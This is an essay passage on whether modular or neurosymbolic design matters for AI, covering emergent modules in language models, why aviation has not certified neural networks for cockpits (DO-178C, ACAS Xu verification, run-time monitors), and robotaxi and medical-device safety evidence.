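The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that a mind needs rules that apply to variables, and that ordinary training does not supply them. In one of his examples, a network is trained to copy binary numbers that all end in 0. It copies 1010 and 1100 correctly, but tends to answer 1110 when given 1111, because training has taught the output unit for the last digit to stay off. A person sees the rule "output whatever came in", where "whatever" is a variable that can stand for any number.

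The examples alone don't settle which rule is right, since "copy the first three digits and write 0" fits them equally well. A person prefers the simpler rule because she has copied things before. I think Marcus is right that a learner needs a preference like this, but Lake and Baroni's puzzles suggest that earlier training can provide it.

Marcus favours hybrids, often called neurosymbolic systems, in which networks handle perception and symbols handle reasoning. Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, describes one by Mao and colleagues that answers questions about pictures. If someone asks how many red cubes there are, one module finds the objects and their properties, another translates the question into a small program, and a third runs the program by selecting the red objects, then the cubes among them, and counting those. If the first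 two modules work correctly, the count will be right. But the programs can use only the operations that the designers put into the language, so asking whether a pile of objects looks likely to fall over requires a new operation. An agent that writes Python also separates writing a program from running it, but it has far fewer limits, and it learned to write the programs from examples. Marcus can fairly claim that the strongest agents use symbols, though his opponents can reply that nobody had to build those symbols into the network.

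### The no-free-lunch argument

Salatiello makes a broader case for designed modules, based partly on the No Free Lunch theorem. According to the theorem, no learning method beats any other on average across all possible problems. A method can do well only if its built-in assumptions, or biases, suit the problem. Salatiello concludes that we should build specialised modules with suitable biases instead of one network for everything.

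The theorem is true, but I doubt that it supports this conclusion. Suppose all eight sequences of three binary digits are equally likely, and a method predicts the third digit from the first two. Every method will be right half of the time, including one that sends each sequence to a specialised module. Specialised modules help only if some sequences are more likely than others, and then a single general method can exploit the pattern too.

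The review itself describes a general bias that seems to suit many problems, toward compositional functions, which can be computed in stages from a few inputs at a time. To approximate such a function of n inputs and smoothness m to within an error of ε, a network with one hidden layer needs about ε^(−n/m) units, while a deep network whose connections include the function's structure needs about (n − 1) × ε^(−2/m). With eight inputs, m = 1 and an error of 0.1, that is 100 million units against 700. Stacking layers is a weak form of compositional design, and almost everyone in deep learning already uses it.

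Stronger forms of compositional design have a mixed record. Salatiello reports that modular networks generalize well to new combinations if the designers know the structure of the task and assign the modules accordingly. When the structure is unknown, as it usually is outside the laboratory, the modules often fail to specialise and bring no consistent benefit. Saltzer likewise objected to hierarchies because the right one is hard to find in advance.

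Salatiello hopes that the brain can suggest the right divisions. In the control of movement, for example, modules in the spinal cord store reusable patterns of muscle activity, so the brain doesn't have to direct each muscle separately. Brains also use little energy. Training GPT-3 took an estimated 1,287 megawatt hours, about 400 times what a human brain uses in 18 years. But some pressures that make brains modular have nothing to do with intelligence. In simulations, networks became modular simply because long connections were penalized, and also when their surroundings kept changing in ways that left the smaller subproblems the same. The penalty on long connections does not apply to a network on a graphics chip, at least not in the same way.

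### Modules that nobody designed

If modules arise in networks with no penalty on connections, the brain's modularity is less likely to be an accident of biology. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for modules in six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks in four areas that rely on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic and code), reasoning about physical objects, and reasoning about other people.

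Each task consists of pairs of almost identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The researchers ran both through the model and gave each neuron a score:

(activity on the first − activity on the second) × sensitivity of the answer to that neuron

If a neuron's activity is 2.0 on one problem and 0.5 on the other, and its sensitivity is 0.4, it scores (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. A neuron scores zero if it responds equally to both problems or if the answer doesn't depend on it. For each task, they kept the highest-scoring 0.1% of neurons.

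Tasks from the same area shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, and tasks from different areas shared 3.0%. The researchers then replaced the activity of one task's neurons with their activity on the alternative problem. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in the same area, but by only 2.5 points on tasks in different areas. When the researchers interfered with the language neurons, the models made grammatical mistakes but mostly kept their ability to reason.

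The separation among the three kinds of reasoning seems to depend on being able to do the reasoning, and not only on vocabulary, such as the words that problems about people share and problems about objects lack. GPT-2, a much weaker model, can represent the meanings of such words but cannot solve the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, language separated from everything else, but the three kinds of reasoning did not separate from one another.

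Han and colleagues compare this to the wings of bats and birds, which evolved separately but are similar because they solve the same problem. I think the comparison is too generous, because language models learn from text that people wrote. If human brains treat social and physical reasoning separately, human writing may too, and the models could have learned the division from us. A network that learned mainly from its own experience, as Sutton wants, would be a more independent case.

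These modules also differ from engineered ones. The four groups of neurons mostly lie side by side in the same layers, with no fixed interface between them, so nobody could replace the neurons for physical reasoning with better ones from another model. Even within an area, most of the important neurons differ from task to task.

A network is compositional only if it reuses the same part wherever the same skill is needed, so having separate neurons for separate subjects is not enough. In an earlier study that Salatiello cites, Csordás and colleagues found groups of weights in smaller networks that performed particular subtasks, but the networks did not reuse those groups when the same rules were needed in different combinations. Research on larger language models has found some components that recur across tasks, including the induction heads that inspired H3.

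One could test whether a network reuses its parts by changing the part that seems to do a particular job, such as carrying a digit, and then looking at everything that depends on it. If the network has a single part for carrying, the same mistake should appear in bare sums, shopping bills and computer programs. If only the bare sums change, the network has learned to carry separately for each kind of problem and may fail on a new kind.

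## Why aviation has held back from deep learning

A network that had learned a separate way to carry digits for each kind of problem could pass every test its makers thought of and still fail in service. Aviation engineers have to rule out such failures before an aircraft carries passengers, which is why Muehlhauser contrasted autopilots with the "kluge" he expected to lead to AGI. Airlines now use deep learning for many jobs on the ground, but as of autumn 2026 no regulator appears to have announced that it has approved a neural network for a certified cockpit.

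Approval here means certification, a regulator's formal finding that a product meets safety requirements. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does so in the EU.

### Severity classes and failure rates

Engineers start by asking what would happen if a function failed. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, describes five classes of hazard, each with a matching level of rigour. The table adds the numerical targets for large airliners and the test coverage required by DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software.

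| Effect of a failure | Highest average rate per flight hour | Software level | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | A | Every condition, shown to matter on its own |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10,000,000 | B | Every outcome of every decision |
| Major: much more work for the crew, perhaps injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | Every line of code |
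| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | No coverage target |
| No safety effect | None | E | No coverage target |

The one-in-a-billion target comes from a rough calculation in the regulators' guidance. Airliners used to have a serious accident about once in a million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators assumed that an airliner might have around 100 possible catastrophic failures. To keep their combined rate at one in ten million, each could have a rate of at most

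10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹

Engineers can often show that hardware meets such a target by combining measured failure rates. If each of three independent pumps has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that all three fail in that hour is one in a billion. This does not work for three copies of the same program, because they contain the same mistakes and will fail together.

DO-178C therefore sets no failure rate for software. It sets objectives for how people must plan, write, review and test the code, and the number of objectives rises with the severity of a failure. Holley, Miller and Halawi (2026), in *The Gold and the Failed Results of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, give the total as 71. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) cites DO-178 as proof that regulators can set verifiable, quantitative safety thresholds for highly complex systems. This overstates what DO-178 does,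 because the numerical thresholds apply to the aircraft's systems, and engineers have to show only that they developed the software with great care.

### From requirement to code to test

Suppose engineers are writing software for ground spoilers, the panels that rise from an airliner's wings after landing to press it onto its wheels. The panels must never rise in flight. From this the engineers derive a more detailed requirement, that the panels may rise only if the pilot has armed them and the wheels are spinning or carrying weight. A programmer then writes

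extend = armed AND (wheels spinning OR weight on wheels)

Reviewers check that every requirement is implemented in code and that every piece of code traces back to a requirement. Testers write tests from the requirements and measure which parts of the code the tests run, a measure called structural coverage. If some code never ran, the tests are incomplete, a requirement is missing, or the code does something nobody asked for.

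For level A software, the tests must also show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Four tests are enough here:

| Armed | Wheels spinning | Weight on wheels | Panels extend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Arming explains the different outcomes in the top two rows, spinning wheels those in the first and third, and weight those in the last two. Testing only these rows saves little work because there are just eight possible combinations, but a decision with 20 conditions needs about 21 tests out of a million combinations. So few tests are enough because testers can also read the line of code and see that it contains nothing else.

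Now suppose the software is a trained network that looks for other aircraft in camera images. Engineers can still write the top requirement, for instance that it must detect a light aircraft three kilometres away in daylight. They cannot write the requirement below it, because nobody knows how to define a light aircraft in terms of pixels. The FAA's roadmap describes the links between requirements as "broken" at this point, since the designer cannot derive requirements that directly describe the network. Engineers can show that the code multiplies the right weights in the right order, which the FAA considers entirely conventional work, but they cannot trace the weights to any requirement.

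Structural coverage also loses its meaning. A network runs on a short loop of multiplications and additions, so a single photograph can exercise every line of the code, and testers who search for unexercised code will find none, whatever unwanted behaviour the network has learned. Testers could instead check that each of the network's units has been both active and inactive, which a few images might achieve. But what the network does depends on the combination of active and inactive units, and a network of only 300 such units has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

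Engineers also have to list the ways each component can fail and what each failure would do to the aircraft. The FAA warns that engineers may be unable to identify a neural network's abnormal behaviour at all, in which case they could not complete the list.

The neural networks that companies want to certify always give the same answer to the same input. Bas Gouverneur of Daedalean, a Swiss company that makes a traffic detector, told Scerri that the company "locks" its network before installing it, so the network does not learn in flight and is in essence deterministic. People often call neural networks unpredictable because they can give different answers to the same input, but *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) makes this point about models that choose their output partly at random, as chatbots usually do. The uncertainty that matters for certification is that nobody can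 say in advance how a network will respond to a picture unlike any its maker has tried.

### Three billion hours

Could a company skip the chain of requirements and simply fly its system until everyone is convinced? If catastrophic failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a billion, testers need this chance to be no more than 5% when λ is 10⁻⁹. With no failures at all, they need

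T = ln 20 / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 billion hours

One aircraft flying day and night would take about 340,000 years to fly the required hours, and a thousand aircraft would take about 340. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. Changing the software would restart the count, unless engineers could show that the change was harmless. That is hard to show after retraining, which may adjust every weight.

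Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also examined a popular workaround, in which separate teams each write a version of the same program. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. However, different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, and testers could confirm that the failures are independent only by watching for joint failures over billions of hours. Two neural networks trained on similar pictures also tend to fail on the same cases.

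Simulators can produce flight hours cheaply, but those hours include only the hazards that someone has put into the simulator. If it has no hot-air balloons, a billion simulated hours will provide no evidence about them.

The limit applies equally to handwritten software, which is why DO-178C relies so heavily on reviews and traceability. Deep learning is at a disadvantage because it weakens these alternatives to testing. For less severe failures, though, testing alone can provide much of the evidence needed. Demonstrating a rate of one failure in 100,000 hours takes only about 300,000 hours without a failure, which 100 aircraft flying continuously could complete in just over four months. This supports the FAA's plan to gain experience on less critical functions first, provided that the test flights resemble the flights customers will make.

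### The networks for ACAS Xu

The best-studied attempt to prove properties of a learned aviation system concerns collision avoidance. Airliners have long carried equipment that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. For a newer family of systems, ACAS X, designers built a probabilistic model of encounters in which either aircraft may manoeuvre unexpectedly, with a large penalty for collisions and a small one for needless alerts. A computer then worked backwards from the moment of closest approach to find the advice with the lowest expected penalty in every situation, and stored the results in a table. The FAA counts this as machine learning, although the computer was solving a model that people had specified.

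ACAS Xu, the drone version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system, needed tables of more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for an aircraft's computers. In 2016 Kyle Julian and colleagues at Stanford trained neural networks to reproduce the tables, which cut the storage about a thousandfold. In simulations, the networks avoided collisions about as well as the tables. Engineers can check a table entry by entry, but the same check on a network would miss the answers it gives for situations between the entries.

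In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues, also at Stanford, published *Reluplex*, a method for proving statements about such networks. Each unit in these networks computes max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. A unit is therefore either off, with an output of 0, or on, with an output of z. Once we know which units are on, the rest is linear arithmetic.

A network with two units shows how a proof can work. Let the input x lie between 0 and 1, and let

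a = max(0, x − 0.5)

b = max(0, 0.5 − x)

y = a + b

We want to prove that y never exceeds 0.5. A quick check shows that a and b are each at most 0.5, so y is at most 1. That bound is too loose, so we split the problem into two cases. If x is 0.5 or more, b is off and y = x − 0.5, which is at most 0.5. If x is less than 0.5, a is off and y = 0.5 − x, which is also at most 0.5. The two cases cover every possible input, which testing could not do because there are infinitely many.

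Each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks had 300 units, far too many to split every one. Reluplex adapts a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. It lets some units temporarily break the max rule, tries to repair them, and splits a unit into its two cases only when repairs keep failing. Katz and colleagues used it to check ten properties, such as that a network never rates "clear of conflict" as the best advice when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. They proved several, ran out of time in some cases, and found inputs that violated others. Finding violations is also useful because engineers can then correct them.

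Newer solvers compute bounds for many cases at once on graphics chips. They can prove many of the ACAS Xu properties in seconds and handle some image classifiers with millions of weights. But in the worst case, the time needed can still grow exponentially with the number of units, and the properties proved for image classifiers are usually much narrower. A typical one is that changing every pixel of one photograph by a tiny amount will not change the label.

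The size of the network is only part of the difficulty. The ACAS Xu networks take five inputs, including the distance to the intruder and the two aircraft's speeds, so engineers can describe a dangerous situation exactly. They can also look up the right advice in the original table. The traffic detector has neither advantage. Engineers could prove that slightly brightening a picture never makes an aircraft disappear from the detector's output, but they cannot define the set of all pictures that contain an aircraft, so they cannot state a general property to prove.

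### Letting a simple monitor take over

Engineers can accept a component they cannot verify if a simpler one can take over. In run-time assurance, a monitor checks the unverified component and switches to the backup before the aircraft becomes unsafe. Engineers then apply full certification standards to the monitor, the switch and the backup.

Suppose a learned controller flies a delivery drone that must never go below 100 metres on its way to its destination. The backup does nothing except climb. If the drone is descending at v metres per second, the backup takes t seconds to respond, and it can then accelerate upwards at a metres per second squared, the drone will lose

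v × t + v² / (2a)

metres before it stops descending. With v = 10, t = 1 and a = 2, that is 10 + 25 = 35 metres. The monitor therefore has to switch at 135 metres or higher. At 20 metres per second the drone needs 120 metres, so the monitor has to switch at 220.

As with the water tank, nobody needs to know how the learned controller works, but the guarantee holds only while its assumptions are true. If a downdraught halves the backup's upward acceleration, a drone that switches at 135 metres will lose 60 metres of height and end up 25 metres too low.

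The arrangement can also make testing feasible. Suppose the learned controller needs rescuing once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and backup fail in one rescue out of a million. The drone will then break the rule about once in a billion hours. Testers can stage three million rescues in a simulator, but nobody can fly three billion hours. The calculation fails if a common cause defeats both parts, such as ice on one sensor that gives the controller and the monitor the same bad data.

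The FAA wants research on whether designers can validate the model inside the monitor and how confident they can be in the backup. It also asks why a backup that is guaranteed to be safe isn't the primary system. The drone's backup can't be the primary system because it only climbs, and the drone has to deliver parcels. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project that examined run-time assurance among other methods, still concluded that safety assurance and certification need significant advances.

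Run-time assurance helps much less with perception. Daedalean's detector uses a camera to look for drones, gliders and aircraft whose transponders (radio devices that report position) are missing or silent. A simple monitor could compare the detector's output with transponder signals, but it would miss the aircraft that the camera is there to find. In a joint report with Daedalean, EASA considered a monitor that checks whether an image is unlike those in the training data. That is sensible, but this check is itself statistical, so engineers have to specify and test the monitor as well.

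A regulator can also limit when people may use a system. Garmin's Autoland, certified in 2020, lands a small aircraft in an emergency at the push of a button. Aviation Today that year quoted Wes Ryan of the FAA, who described it as the closest thing to AI in new aircraft systems and said the key to certifying it was "to bound where it can be used and how it can be used". If the pilot has collapsed and no one else on board can fly, a system that sometimes fails is still much better than none.

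### Rules and approvals in late 2026

Both regulators expect to admit learned systems gradually. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, sets out four levels:

- At level 0, AI gathers and analyses information with no link to decisions.
- At level 1, it assists a person.
- At level 2, it acts automatically under a person's oversight.
- At level 3, it may act with little or no human intervention.

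EASA published its detailed guidance for levels 1 and 2 in March 2024. In June 2026 it proposed a new issue that adds level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, and it took comments until 12 August.

These are guidance documents, and binding rules are taking longer. EASA published its first proposal on trustworthy AI in November 2025, covering AI assurance, human factors and ethics. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that it would follow in 2026. As of September 2026, EASA had not yet responded to comments on the first proposal or published the second, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. In the meantime, EASA applies its guidance to individual projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for one product.

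The FAA thinks its existing regulations for aircraft systems will be adequate, because they require equipment to do its job safely and leave the method open. But it has no agreed way to show that a learned system complies. Its 2024 roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service and which the FAA gives a lower priority. The FAA thought internationally agreed methods of showing compliance might be possible between 2027 and 2029 for fixed systems in the most critical roles.

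Much now depends on a standard that a joint committee of two industry bodies, SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, has been developing since 2019. It is known as ARP6983 or ED-324. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), which describes a chip design for running neural networks, the standard follows a W-shaped process. Conventional development is V-shaped, with requirements going down one side and the matching tests going up the other. The W has one V for designing and validating the trained model, and another for implementing it on the aircraft's hardware and verifying the result. The second V relies heavily on DO-178C and its hardware counterpart, so the new material mainly covers the design and validation of the trained model, which DO-178C cannot handle.

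In August 2025, SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the standard's publication date, but in late October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target publication date of 31 December. Supporting documents, including an analysis of what reinforcement learning would require, are due in mid-2027.

The expected date of the first approval has slipped repeatedly. Daedalean and the avionics maker Avidyne developed PilotEye, a traffic detector for small aircraft that alerts the pilot to other aircraft but makes no decisions. Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021, with EASA reviewing it at the same time, and an early road map from Daedalean showed certification in 2023. Warwick, in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*, reported that the company expected it by early 2025. In August 2025 it was due later that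 year, according to *Why the Aviation Industry Is Taking a More Cautious Approach to A.I* (Cote, 2025). CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* cites an EASA manager who thought an AI traffic detector might be certified early in 2026.

In July 2026 EASA approved a system for Embraer's E2 airliner that warns pilots of a runway overrun, but nothing in the announcement indicates that the system learned from data. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, had named such systems as the likely first use of AI. AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer's E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026) describes only "predictive algorithms", and engineers can predict a landing distance from speed, position and runway length with ordinary physics.

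### Where airlines already use learning

Machine learning is common in aviation outside the cockpit. Holley and colleagues mention Lufthansa predicting winds to save fuel and avoid delays, American Airlines assigning gates to shorten taxi times, and Airbus and Boeing analysing flight data to predict which parts will need maintenance. Airport security also uses it. In January 2026 SeeTrue (2026) announced that its software for spotting prohibited items in baggage scans had been certified by the European Civil Aviation Conference.

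These uses are easier to accept because a mistake usually costs money or another safeguard can still catch it. If a model wrongly predicts that a fuel pump is about to fail, a mechanic inspects a healthy pump. If it misses a failing one, the normal inspections and cockpit warnings are still there. An operator reviews the baggage software's alerts.

A model's use can become critical even if the model doesn't change. For example, if an airline trusts a network's pump predictions enough to stop routine inspections, the network's output then determines whether a worn pump stays on the aircraft. Under EASA's proposal, a tool may need no formal qualification if someone independently checks its output in full, but a tool that people rely on without such a check should meet a standard that matches the risk.

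### What the caution rests on

Opacity seems to matter mostly because it removes the detailed analysis that lets conventional software be approved with a practical amount of testing. People in the industry often blame opacity itself. In 2020 Monty Christy, who founded an aerospace company, called for a "white box" that shows why an AI system made each decision. But regulators already license pilots, whose decision-making is also opaque, through examinations and supervised flying. Pilots differ from networks in other ways, since they can say that they are unsure and two pilots rarely make the same mistake at the same time, whereas every copy of a network will. Engineers can also sometimes prove things about a network they can't read, as ACAS Xu shows.

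Missing specifications are harder to remove as an obstacle, and they affect conventional software too. Boeing's MCAS, a flight control function on the 737 MAX, pushed the noses of two airliners down because of faulty sensor readings, and both crashed. People had written its code line by line but had not specified a safe response to a faulty sensor. A specification for a camera system is much harder to write. Transparency would help. If engineers could see that a detector looks for dark shapes against a bright sky, they could predict that it would miss a white glider over snow. Someone would still have to decide which shapes and backgrounds the detector must handle.

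Rare events make both problems worse. If a hazard occurs once in ten million flight hours and a company trains its network on 10,000 hours of recordings, the chance that the recordings contain an example is about one in 1,000. People can reason about a hazard they have never seen and write a rule for it. A network may generalize correctly to it, but its makers have little evidence whether it will. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* lists rare weather, unusual equipment failures and incomplete sensor data among the conditions that developers have to account for, however accurate the model is overall.

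For functions whose failure would be catastrophic, missing specifications and rare events are enough on their own to justify the delay. They explain much less of the delay for PilotEye, which only advises the pilot. Daedalean aimed for level C, where 100 aircraft could fly the test hours in a few months. Institutional habit, the lack of an agreed standard and any difficulties the companies had with their own product are all plausible reasons why PilotEye is still unapproved nearly five years after the application. Outsiders cannot yet separate these causes, which is one reason to be careful about drawing conclusions about AGI from aviation's record. If regulators approve PilotEye soon after SAE and EUROCAE publish their standard, the missing standard was probably the main obstacle.

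## Whether industry's demands steer the path to AGI

Aviation's caution matters for AGI only if it changes what AI developers build. The argument that it does has four steps:

- Some industries refuse systems they cannot certify.
- Refusal costs developers money, and also the data their systems would have collected in service.
- Developers will therefore pay for transparent design.
- Transparent design will then bring AGI sooner.

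The same facts can also be read the opposite way. Aviation engineers get much of their assurance by avoiding the methods that made AI general. On this reading, airlines will keep buying narrow software that engineers can trace line by line, while other companies build AGI from opaque networks.

Aviation alone can't show which reading is right, because learned systems are still barely used in cockpits. Driving is a better test because it is also dangerous, and companies have already used large neural networks to drive cars with nobody at the wheel.

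### Permission to drive

In the United States, regulators certify aircraft, but carmakers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. Those standards don't cover the software that does the driving. Some states also require permits. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report crashes involving automated cars, so it gets much of its evidence after the cars are on the road.

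Regulators can learn from experience in this way because ordinary driving is far more dangerous than flying. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives a rate of 4.06 crashes per million miles for people driving in the same places as Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. The reasoning that led to three billion flight hours for an airliner here gives

ln 20 / 0.00000406 ≈ 740,000 miles

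without a crash, for 95% confidence that a fleet crashes less often than people do. A hundred cars that each drive 100 miles a day would cover that in 74 days. Deaths take longer to measure. Americans have about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need some 250 million miles without one. Waymo's fleet had driven 270 million by the end of June 2026, but the company changed its software many times along the way.

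Road testing can therefore show that an opaque driving system is reliable enough, but flight testing can't show this for an airliner's flight controls. This weakens any inference from aviation to industry in general, because certification blocks opaque systems most firmly where people tolerate almost no failures, and few industries are as strict.

### From pipelines to learned networks

The traditional self-driving program is a pipeline. Perception finds the objects around the car, prediction estimates where they will go, and planning chooses a path between them. Engineers can test each stage separately, and when the car brakes for no reason, they can look for the stage that went wrong.

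Waymo started with separate models for jobs such as detecting pedestrians and green lights. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the result as "modular spaghetti" that became unmaintainable at scale. The company moved to a few large models that learn from data what is relevant. This roughly matches what Ethiraj and Levinthal's simulation implies for designers who don't know where the boundaries between modules belong.

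Tesla went further and now trains one network on examples of driving, from camera images to steering. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI work, said that the company had used a modular approach because it was easier to debug, but that "codifying human values was really difficult", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. His example is a car that has to choose between driving through a large puddle and entering the oncoming lane. The oncoming lane is usually the worse choice, but here the driver can see that it is empty. A programmer would struggle to write down how large a puddle justifies how much risk. *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving* quotes this example at length and objects that such a network may only have learned to swerve around dark, shiny patches. It could then swerve around a sheet of black plastic,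 and engineers would have trouble finding out why.

Waymo's present design lies between a pipeline and a single network. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three main components, which the company trains together:

- A sensor encoder combines camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar data, and quickly locates the objects around the car.
- A vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes from camera images.
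- A decoder uses both to predict what other road users will do and to propose a path.

Suppose a vehicle is burning beside the road ahead. The encoder correctly classifies the lane as clear. The vision-language model recognises the fire and signals that the car should avoid it, and the decoder proposes a turn. A separate validation layer checks the proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws before the car follows it.

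The components exchange learned lists of numbers, which avoids losing information at a fixed interface. They also produce readable descriptions of objects and roads, so engineers can check whether the encoder detected a pedestrian, even if they can't say why the decoder produced a left turn instead of a stop. The validation layer is more complex than the monitor on the delivery drone, because Waymo built it with AI techniques too.

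Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Waymo's post gives no test results to support this, and Axios pointed out that the standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo. Wayve, a British company that promotes a single network, nevertheless shows a "safety expert sub-system" in its own diagram. Understanding AI suggests that both camps probably exaggerate their differences. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov said there was no consensus yet on whether a driving system should have one component or several.

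The need to prove safety led Waymo to keep some readable outputs, but not to return to hand-built interfaces. Even this market leader now relies on networks whose reasoning nobody can fully read.

### What the crash figures show

Several groups with different interests have compared robotaxis with human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, published *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* in July 2026. Its researchers used some mileage data from Waymo. Waymo publishes its own, larger comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims that Waymo carried out with the insurer Swiss Re.

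Tesla's record is shorter and more disputed. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* reports the company's own figures from October 2026. Fortune (2026) covered the earlier period, when most of the cars still carried safety monitors. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026), a critical commentator writing as Motorhead counted crashes in federal filings.

| Fleet | Who produced the figures | Miles | Result |
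|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | IIHS | About 50 million | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers |
| Waymo | Waymo | 270 million | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer with serious injuries |
| Waymo | Waymo and Swiss Re | 25.3 million | 88% fewer property-damage claims, 92% fewer bodily-injury claims |
| Tesla, mostly with monitors | Fortune | About 800,000 | 14 crashes, four to eight times the human rate |
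| Tesla, driverless | Tesla | 3.1 million | No injuries |
| Tesla, driverless | Motorhead | Nearly 2 million | 24 crashes, one with a hospitalisation |

The evidence for Waymo's safety is strong, partly because an outside body reached the same broad conclusion as the company, but it has limits. IIHS found that Waymo's cars crashed 76% less often than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% less often in San Francisco, and 4% more often in Austin, where the sample was small. TechSpot notes that the cars drove on slower streets, not highways, and that the human average includes drunk drivers.

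Injury figures also make robotaxis' driving look safer than it is, because many of the cars are empty and have no passenger to injure. Jang (2026) found in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that the car had no passenger in 52% of the driverless crashes reported to NHTSA. Jang calculated that this accounts for about 42% of the apparent difference between robotaxis and human drivers in how often a crash injures someone.

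Jang's other result is harder to explain away. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the robotaxi hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit the robotaxi from behind. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study, found that Waymo's cars rear-ended others 91% less often than human drivers did and were themselves rear-ended 40% less often. Dividing the remaining 9% by the remaining 60% gives a ratio of 0.15, close to Jang's 0.12. The two studies used different methods but share many of the same crash reports, so they are not fully independent.

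Tesla's figures show how easily a small sample can mislead in either direction. In July 2026 the company cited 380,000 unsupervised miles with no "notable" incidents (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By Tesla's later estimate, human drivers would cause about 9.1 injury crashes in 3.1 million miles, or 1.1 in 380,000. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would therefore have no injury crashes over 380,000 miles about a third of the time (e^(−1.1)). By October, at 3.1 million miles, the same calculation gave odds of roughly one in 9,000, which would be impressive if the crash count and the estimate were both right.

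Motorhead's count includes a driverless crash that put someone in hospital, which conflicts with Tesla's figure of zero. One injury crash against an expected 9.1 would still be a good result, so the expected figure matters more, and it comes from Tesla. It also matters who was driving, and according to Motorhead a remote operator was steering in five of Tesla's crashes, three of them after the company removed its safety monitors in January. In four of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't continue by itself.

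Fortune's comparison probably overstates how dangerous Tesla is. NHTSA requires companies to report scrapes that most people would never mention to the police, and Jang judged that only about a quarter of all reported crashes were clearly or possibly serious enough for a police report. If that share applied to Tesla, three or four of its 14 crashes would be that serious, compared with about 1.6 for the average driver over the same distance, by the federal estimate Fortune used. That is worse than average, but the numbers are too small to say by how much.

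These comparisons don't isolate the effect of architecture, so Waymo's safer record can't be credited to its readable outputs. Waymo uses lidar, radar and detailed maps, Tesla relies on cameras, and the two companies operate different services in different places. Waymo's record does show that a company can put large opaque networks into a safety-critical service, with extra checks around them, and crash much less often than human drivers.

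### Doctors' devices and a safety engineer's doubts

Regulators have also allowed opaque systems in medicine. By mid-2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, most of them for reading medical images. Most makers qualified by showing that their device was substantially equivalent to one already on the market, often by testing it on stored scans with known diagnoses. The FDA can accept such evidence without an explanation of how the network reached each answer, partly because a doctor usually reviews the result. Reviewers have criticised the evidence as thin, especially where no one has tested whether patients do better. Still, developers of medical AI have had little reason to conclude that regulators will reject a system because nobody can explain how it reaches its answers.

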